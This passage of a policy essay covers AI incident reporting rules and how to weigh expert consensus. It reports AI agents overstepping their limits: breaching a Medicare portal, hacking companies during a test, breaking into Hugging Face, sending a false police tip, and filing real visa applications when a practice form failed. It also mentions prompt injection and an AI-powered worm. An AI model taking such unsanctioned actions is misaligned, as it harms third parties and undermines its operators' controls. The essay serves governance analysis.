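Another case from 2026 shows how closely incident reporting depends on monitoring. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The police criticised the delay, most of which passed before the company knew about the tip.

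California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a shorter deadline would not speed up detection. If a company takes 60 days to notice an incident and then uses the full 15 days, the authorities learn of it after 75 days. Cutting the deadline to 3 days would reduce the total to 63 days, a drop of only 16%. Halving the detection time and keeping the 15-day deadline would reduce it to 45 days.

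Companies sometimes delay reporting an incident after they discover it. After OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A short deadline would help in such cases if the incidents were reportable, but Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard in the state laws.

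GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the victims, and takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting rules. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because California keeps incident reports confidential and the public might not know if a developer had filed one.

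### Federal steps in October 2026

The US federal government began to act after further disclosures. Anthropic revealed in October that it had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, none of which the department processed.

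The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told AI developers to report any incident involving their models at once and to repair the damage quickly, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents.

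According to Hoefer, this guidance uses the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so undermines its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies offer channels for sharing information about both, and ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes.

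The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly count as a control incident under this definition, although it was not reportable in California. But companies are free to ignore the guidance, and the task force's demand for immediate disclosure may not be legally enforceable. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

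Hoefer also warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. Participants in the 2023 workshop raised the same problem, which remains unsolved more than three years later. The logs and root-cause analyses that make a report more useful to other developers also make it more useful in court, so a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to volunteer as little as possible.

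### How far reporting has spread

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries for *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference published in November. The assessment used public information up to the end of August. Around a quarter of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for "risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing", compared with around two thirds for identifying and continuously monitoring risks and around 40% for responding to incidents and learning from them.

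In the assessment, monitoring was more common than reporting, even though the 2023 respondents supported the two almost equally. However, the assessment covered countries' capacity to monitor risks, while the survey covered developers' monitoring of their own products. Monitoring may be more common partly because governments can start it without making companies hand over embarrassing information.

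The figure of a quarter also needs some caution because it represents about six countries, and Qiao and colleagues warn against using their sample to rank countries or draw conclusions about those outside it. Like the 2023 survey statement, their indicator combines incident reporting with near-miss sharing. This makes it hard to distinguish a country with a strict duty to report accidents but no system for near misses from one with a weak version of both.

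In 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information about one at any of them. Several of these companies published reports on how people misused their models. These reports are useful, but the companies choose which cases to include, and misuse by criminals embarrasses them less than a model that misbehaves on its own.

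A July 2026 review by Sidhu and colleagues suggests why progress has been slow even where governments want reports. None of the EU, California and New York laws they compare defines the general term "incident". AI also has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, as mature high-risk industries routinely do.

The forms also leave basic questions open. The European Commission's template includes an incident's end date but doesn't specify whether that is when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. Its questions about who was affected focus on users, so they fit the Hugging Face case poorly, where the victim was another company. There is also no agreed way to count repeated failures. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could count as one incident or 20. California's penalty is per violation, so if the applications had been reportable there, counting them separately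 might have raised the maximum penalty for hiding them from $1 million to $20 million.

Laws aimed at large developers can also miss incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that thresholds based on computing power don't account for what an agent can do with its tools and permissions. Companies often cannot see how people use models they have released for anyone to download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. The 2023 statement placed the duty on AGI labs alone, so it provides little evidence about whether experts would support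 this.

### What experts expect governments to manage

Experts can support a policy but have little confidence in those who would carry it out. In a separate survey, the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI development, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented.

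This 5% comes from different people than the 96% from 2023, and they answered a much broader question, so the difference doesn't show that experts changed their minds. The two results are also compatible, because someone can want companies to report near misses and still doubt that any agency will have the staff or legal powers to use the reports. None of the surveys above asked the same experts both whether labs should report incidents and whether they expected governments to make reporting work, so nobody knows how many of the 49 supporters had such doubts.

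More than 70% of the foreign policy experts considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. Events in 2026 partly fit this expectation. Within three months of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had asked for a stricter state law and federal agencies had published definitions of incidents and near misses. But at the end of November, California's law still defined incidents narrowly, and the laws due to start in New York and Illinois in January used essentially the same definition. If another company's agents broke into Hugging Face next year and did similar damage, the developer would probably still not have to report it under any of the three laws.

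## How much weight expert agreement should carry in policy

California's reporting law leaves out most near misses, although 49 of 51 experts agreed in 2023 that labs should report them. For a legislator thinking about widening the law, the weight of that agreement depends mostly on what the experts know and whether they formed their views independently.

### The case for deference

Specialists know things about frontier AI that are hard to learn from outside. Those who build and test the models, for example, know which events a company's logs record and which failures never become public. Legislators have little proof to rely on instead. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with medicine, where policymakers often give priority to randomised trials. They consider the science of AI too immature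 for that standard and recommend a broader range of evidence, including simulations and the history of other industries.

A trial of incident reporting would be especially hard to run. Only a few companies build frontier models, so researchers couldn't compare large groups of companies with and without reporting, and the models would be out of date before the results came in. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes structured expert judgement as one of the only options when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence. A government that ignores the experts still has to decide, and may rely on lobbyists instead.

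Agreement also carries more weight when it comes from people with different interests. In 2023, lab staff, academics and civil society respondents supported incident reporting almost equally. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals, including one from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups that concentrates on consumer safety and competition. Those groups also want developers to report serious risks quickly. They have a different account of what is wrong with AI, so a shared theory of how it could cause a catastrophe is unlikely to explain why they want the same rule.

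OpenAI and the civil society groups agree less about monitoring. OpenAI's 2023 proposal has the company monitor its own models, while the civil society groups want independent auditors to do it.

### Why many judges can beat one

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group is more reliable than its members. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every judge has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of judges grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

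Suppose *p* is 0.6. With three judges, the chance that all are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 51 judges, the majority is right about 93% of the time. But if *p* were 0.4, the majority of 51 would be wrong about 93% of the time, so a large group helps only if its members tend to be right.

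If experts judged independently, a lopsided vote would be far more persuasive than a bare majority. Suppose 49 independent judges say incident reporting reduces accidents, one says it doesn't, and one has no opinion. If each has a 60% chance of being right whichever answer is correct, every "yes" multiplies the odds in favour by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and the "no" divides them by 1.5. Together the votes multiply the odds by 1.5⁴⁸, or about 280 million. A questionnaire shouldn't make anyone that confident, which suggests that the assumption of independence is badly wrong.

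### What shared sources and networks do

Experts' errors can be linked even if the experts don't copy one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who vote secretly and have never met may have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. When one of them is wrong, the others are then more likely to be wrong too.

When experts rely on the same evidence, that evidence limits how accurate even a very large group can be. Suppose the shared evidence supports the correct answer on 85% of questions, and each expert is right 70% of the time on those questions and 30% of the time on the rest. A single expert is then right 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 64% of the time. The majority's accuracy approaches 85% as the group grows but can't exceed it, because adding people makes the majority more likely to follow the evidence even when it is misleading.

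The loss is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates. If the errors of *n* experts each have a variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is

(σ² ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

An average of *k* independent experts would have a variance of σ² ÷ *k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be equally informative:

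*k* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies a formula to committees that has the same divisor used earlier to discount 45 ratings from one person. With a correlation of 0.1, 51 experts are equivalent to 51 ÷ 6 = 8.5 independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to 51 ÷ 11, or about 4.6.

| Correlation between errors | Independent experts equivalent to 51 | Independent experts equivalent to 500 | Limit for any number |
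|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 500 | None |
| 0.05 | 14.6 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the imaginary vote above, dividing the 48 net votes by 6 as a rough adjustment leaves 8, which would multiply the odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26. With a correlation of 0.2, the odds would rise only about sixfold. Even that increase supports incident reporting, but a reasonable sceptic could remain unconvinced.

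A little imitation is enough to produce such a correlation. In one classic model, each person sometimes copies an opinion leader and otherwise judges alone. If each follower copies a third of the time, any two followers both copy on about one question in nine, and their answers have a correlation of about 0.11. Discussion can have a similar effect. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) describes evidence that people's predictions become more correlated when they see one another's, and that the group's accuracy can fall. Delphi panels accept this risk so that people can learn from each other's reasons.

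Averaging experts' answers does not reduce an error that they all make to the same degree. If all 51 experts overestimate how candid companies will be in their reports by ten percentage points, their average will also be ten points too high, and surveying a thousand similar people would not correct it.

#### The correlation is unknown

Nobody knows *r* for AI governance experts. To measure it, researchers would need many questions with known answers, to see whether experts tend to be wrong on the same ones. They can't infer *r* from high agreement, because experts also agree when they are all correct.

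*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much AI models' errors overlap by comparing nine models' verdicts with known answers on 1,000 items. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Human experts may be less alike than these models, but the result is a good reason not to treat unanimity as proof.

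When the correlation among experts is unknown, one cautious response is to ignore most of them. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) studied decision-makers who want the best result they can guarantee under the worst possible correlation. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, they can do no better than to use one source. This is too pessimistic for most policy, since the worst case is usually unlikely.

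Looking for experts who would make different mistakes makes more sense than adding more of the same kind. At a correlation of 0.1, ten more similar experts would raise the equivalent number of independent experts from 8.5 to only 8.7. A single equally accurate expert whose errors were unrelated to theirs, perhaps an aviation accident investigator, would raise it to 9.5 if given the right weight.

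### Lab staff and their employers' interests

Lab staff who support incident reporting seem to be speaking against their own interests, and people tend to believe such statements because few would lie to their own disadvantage.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a lab employee would endorse a useful duty 90% of the time but a useless one only 30% of the time, because it would burden the employer. An endorsement then triples the odds that the duty is useful. If the duty is so vague that it barely burdens the employer, the employee might endorse a useless one 75% of the time, and an endorsement would raise the odds by only a fifth.

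The second case may be closer to the truth. The statement "Report accidents and near misses" sets no deadline or penalty, and employees answered anonymously. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, lab staff supported publishing the results of internal risk assessments more strongly than other groups did (a mean of 1.65, against 1.00 among academics and 1.33 in civil society). That seems to go against their employers' interests, but the statement exempted anything that would unduly reveal proprietary information. Lab staff gave less support than the other two groups to an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board (1.12, against 1.73 and 1.36). Chance could explain either gap, but lab staff were also less supportive of pausing development and notifying governments.

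Regulation can even help large companies by burdening their smaller rivals. A reporting team that costs $2 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $10 million. This is less of a concern with California's law, because few small companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would be more of a concern if legislators required reports from every business that deploys an AI agent.

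An employee's interests also differ from the employer's. A safety researcher might gain staff and influence from a duty that the chief executive would rather avoid. Outside the labs, academics and nonprofit staff often depend on a few funders, and two employees of these funders are among the named respondents. A funder worried about catastrophic risk will probably support organisations that share its worry, so several respondents may share its outlook even if nobody pressured them. The researchers relied on experts they knew, which would make this more likely.

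The lab staff's answers are weak evidence that incident reporting is useful, and somewhat better evidence that people inside the companies don't consider it impossible. The evidence would be much stronger if the staff had endorsed a three-day deadline and a fine for hiding incidents.

### Little feedback, and questions of value

AI governance specialists rarely find out whether a rule prevented an accident, so they have had little chance to correct their judgement, unlike weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained. A good reputation doesn't make up for this lack of feedback. William Sutherland and Mark Burgman, whose work the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* describes, point out that highly regarded experts often judge no better than novices. They want policymakers to examine expert estimates as critically as they would examine data. The five proposals that Narayanan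 and colleagues compared are consistent with this concern, because they shared many assumptions but showed no consensus on which techniques reduce risk most effectively.

Part of the question is about values. Condorcet's theorem requires that a correct answer exist before anybody votes. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such answers, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standards a society has already settled on could be enough. Even if there is a correct answer, knowing how a language model works doesn't make a person better at weighing a patient's safety against a company's secrets.

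The earlier condition for endorsing a measure, *q* × *r* × *H* > *c*, where *r* is the share of the risk removed, helps to separate the two parts. Specialists can help to estimate whether companies would follow a reporting rule and how much risk it would then remove, and they can describe the harms and costs. But elected legislators have to decide how to weigh the harms against the costs.

Experts' values matter less when the public shares them. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the public rank the risks of AI in surprisingly similar ways. But the researchers they surveyed came from a much broader field than AI governance, so the finding offers little reassurance that a panel chosen for its work on catastrophic risk shares the public's values.

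### What formal elicitation does differently

Researchers in other fields have developed more demanding ways to use expert opinion. In the slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University defines expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity or process, often as probabilities. The expert therefore estimates something, such as the share of serious incidents that a company would detect within a month, instead of agreeing that companies should monitor.

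In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan argues that on some topics even credentialed experts lack the knowledge to make an informed prediction. Experts also tend to be overconfident, words such as "likely" are inadequate by themselves for expressing uncertainty, and combining experts' answers doesn't always make sense. Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research. It should build on the best research available, and is appropriate only when that research still leaves decision-makers without enough knowledge to act in time.

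#### Testing the experts

In Roger Cooke's "classical model" of elicitation, experts answer calibration questions as well as the questions of interest. Calibration questions come from the experts' own field, and the researchers know the answers or will learn them soon. For each question, an expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

Researchers studying foodborne illness asked 48 experts a calibration question: how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016? The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but combining their full probability distributions gave a median close to 200.

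Many experts do badly on such tests. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi report that only 133 of 516 experts (26%) gave answers statistically compatible with good calibration. The experts' subjects included volcanoes, airport safety and invasive species, most of which have far longer records to learn from than AI governance.

Researchers can then give more weight to experts who have performed well. This makes sense only if the differences between experts persist, which Cooke and colleagues tested by shuffling the answers within each panel. In 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies.

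Weighting seems to help, though less than the headline figure suggests. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), the same researchers report that weighted panels scored better than equally weighted ones on held-back calibration questions in 42 of 49 studies. The weighted panels were slightly less well calibrated but gave narrower and therefore more useful ranges.

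The weighted predictions typically had 39% less error than a simple average of the experts' medians. The researchers also write that they were 65% closer to the truth, but 65% is how much larger the simple average's error was. Most of the improvement came from combining the experts' full distributions, which cut the error by 32% even when every expert had equal weight. Weighting experts by performance then removed about 12% of the remaining error. For a policymaker with little money, asking experts how uncertain they are is probably the first improvement to make.

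Doubts remain, partly because the method's inventor produced much of this evidence. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges that researchers can rarely check predictions about the questions they care about most. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost no choice of elicitation method has much empirical support. However, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang concluded in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes* that weighting experts by their social networks is no substitute for measuring their performance.

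The 2023 survey had no calibration questions, but later surveys could include them. Before California publishes its first annual summary of incident reports, researchers could ask experts to estimate how many reports the state received. Calibration questions could also cover the effects of policy. Several studies in Cooke and colleagues' collection concerned whether grants had helped enrol children in health insurance, a question fairly similar to whether a reporting duty would reveal more incidents.

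### Signed statements and consensus reports

Policymakers also hear from experts through open letters and jointly written reports. These can involve more people, or more prominent people, than a survey, but they measure agreement less well.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing a public request takes more commitment than answering an anonymous survey. But the request is for an international effort, so a chief executive could sign it without offering to slow down alone.

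The number of signatures can't show what share of employees agree. The share who signed would be 23% if 5,000 people could have signed, but 6% if 20,000 could have. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the text. When a survey invites 92 people, readers can at least calculate how much the missing answers could change the result.

Experts who sign the same statement may want different policies. In the comments beside the statement, John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI says "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The signers jointly asked only for the means to slow down, and the statement doesn't mention incident reporting.

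Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) prepared the 2026 Singapore Consensus after a meeting in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from American and Chinese companies and from government safety institutes. They call it a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document". Its priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and monitoring groups of AI agents after deployment so that developers can detect coordinated misuse.

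Such breadth is valuable because American and Chinese experts share fewer sources and interests than colleagues at one lab. But the organisers chose whom to involve, so their list does not show what share of the field agrees, and neither do the employees' signatures. A joint text can also hide disagreement among its contributors. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions often vary more than consensus documents suggest. Including incident reporting in a research agenda means that the contributors think it deserves more work, not necessarily that they think it is ready to become law.

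These documents are also not independent of one another. Stuart Russell, Chris Meserole and Mary Phuong all answered the 2023 survey and contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Dawn Song of Meta signed the employees' statement, served on the Singapore steering committee and advised on the California report. Markus Anderljung, a researcher on the 2023 survey, reviewed a draft of the California report, as did two survey respondents, Gillian Hadfield and Jessica Newman. This overlap is not improper in a small field, but legislators should not count the four documents as four separate confirmations.

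### How much evidence each use needs

A legislature can reasonably use expert agreement to decide what to discuss. A hearing on near-miss reporting requires few resources, and if the experts are wrong, the hearing may reveal it. The 2023 survey is enough for this purpose, provided legislators know who answered it and also invite people whom the researchers left out.

Someone choosing what to study needs to know where experts disagree and why. Research is most valuable when experts are divided, a study could settle the matter, and the answer would change a decision. One question that meets all three conditions is whether companies withhold details when a report could become evidence in court. Written reasons, interviews and "I don't know" answers are better guides to such questions than average agreement. A broad consensus report can then help funders divide the work.

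To choose between designs, regulators need to compare specific rules. A regulator deciding between a 3-day and a 15-day deadline would want experts to estimate how many reports each would produce, how many would contain serious errors, and how much sooner other companies could fix the same fault. Formal elicitation suits this task, preferably with calibration questions and some experts from industries that already have reporting systems. The 2023 survey didn't ask about deadlines, so it can't inform this choice.

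A legal mandate needs the most justification, because it imposes costs on people who never agreed to it. Legislators should have evidence that the rule is likely to work, an estimate of its costs, and a chance to hear from the companies and from people harmed by incidents. They should also have an argument they can check for themselves. For incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues argue that even a perfectly designed safety policy can't prevent every serious failure, so governments need a way to learn about the harms that do occur. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on how many experts accept it.

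A mandate needs stronger evidence beyond expert agreement if it costs more or is harder for legislators to reverse. Expert agreement and a sound argument could be enough to justify a requirement to report near misses on a short form, if it expires after three years unless the legislature renews it, but not a permanent licensing system that could keep companies out of the market. The temporary rule would also produce reports that legislators could use to decide whether to renew it.
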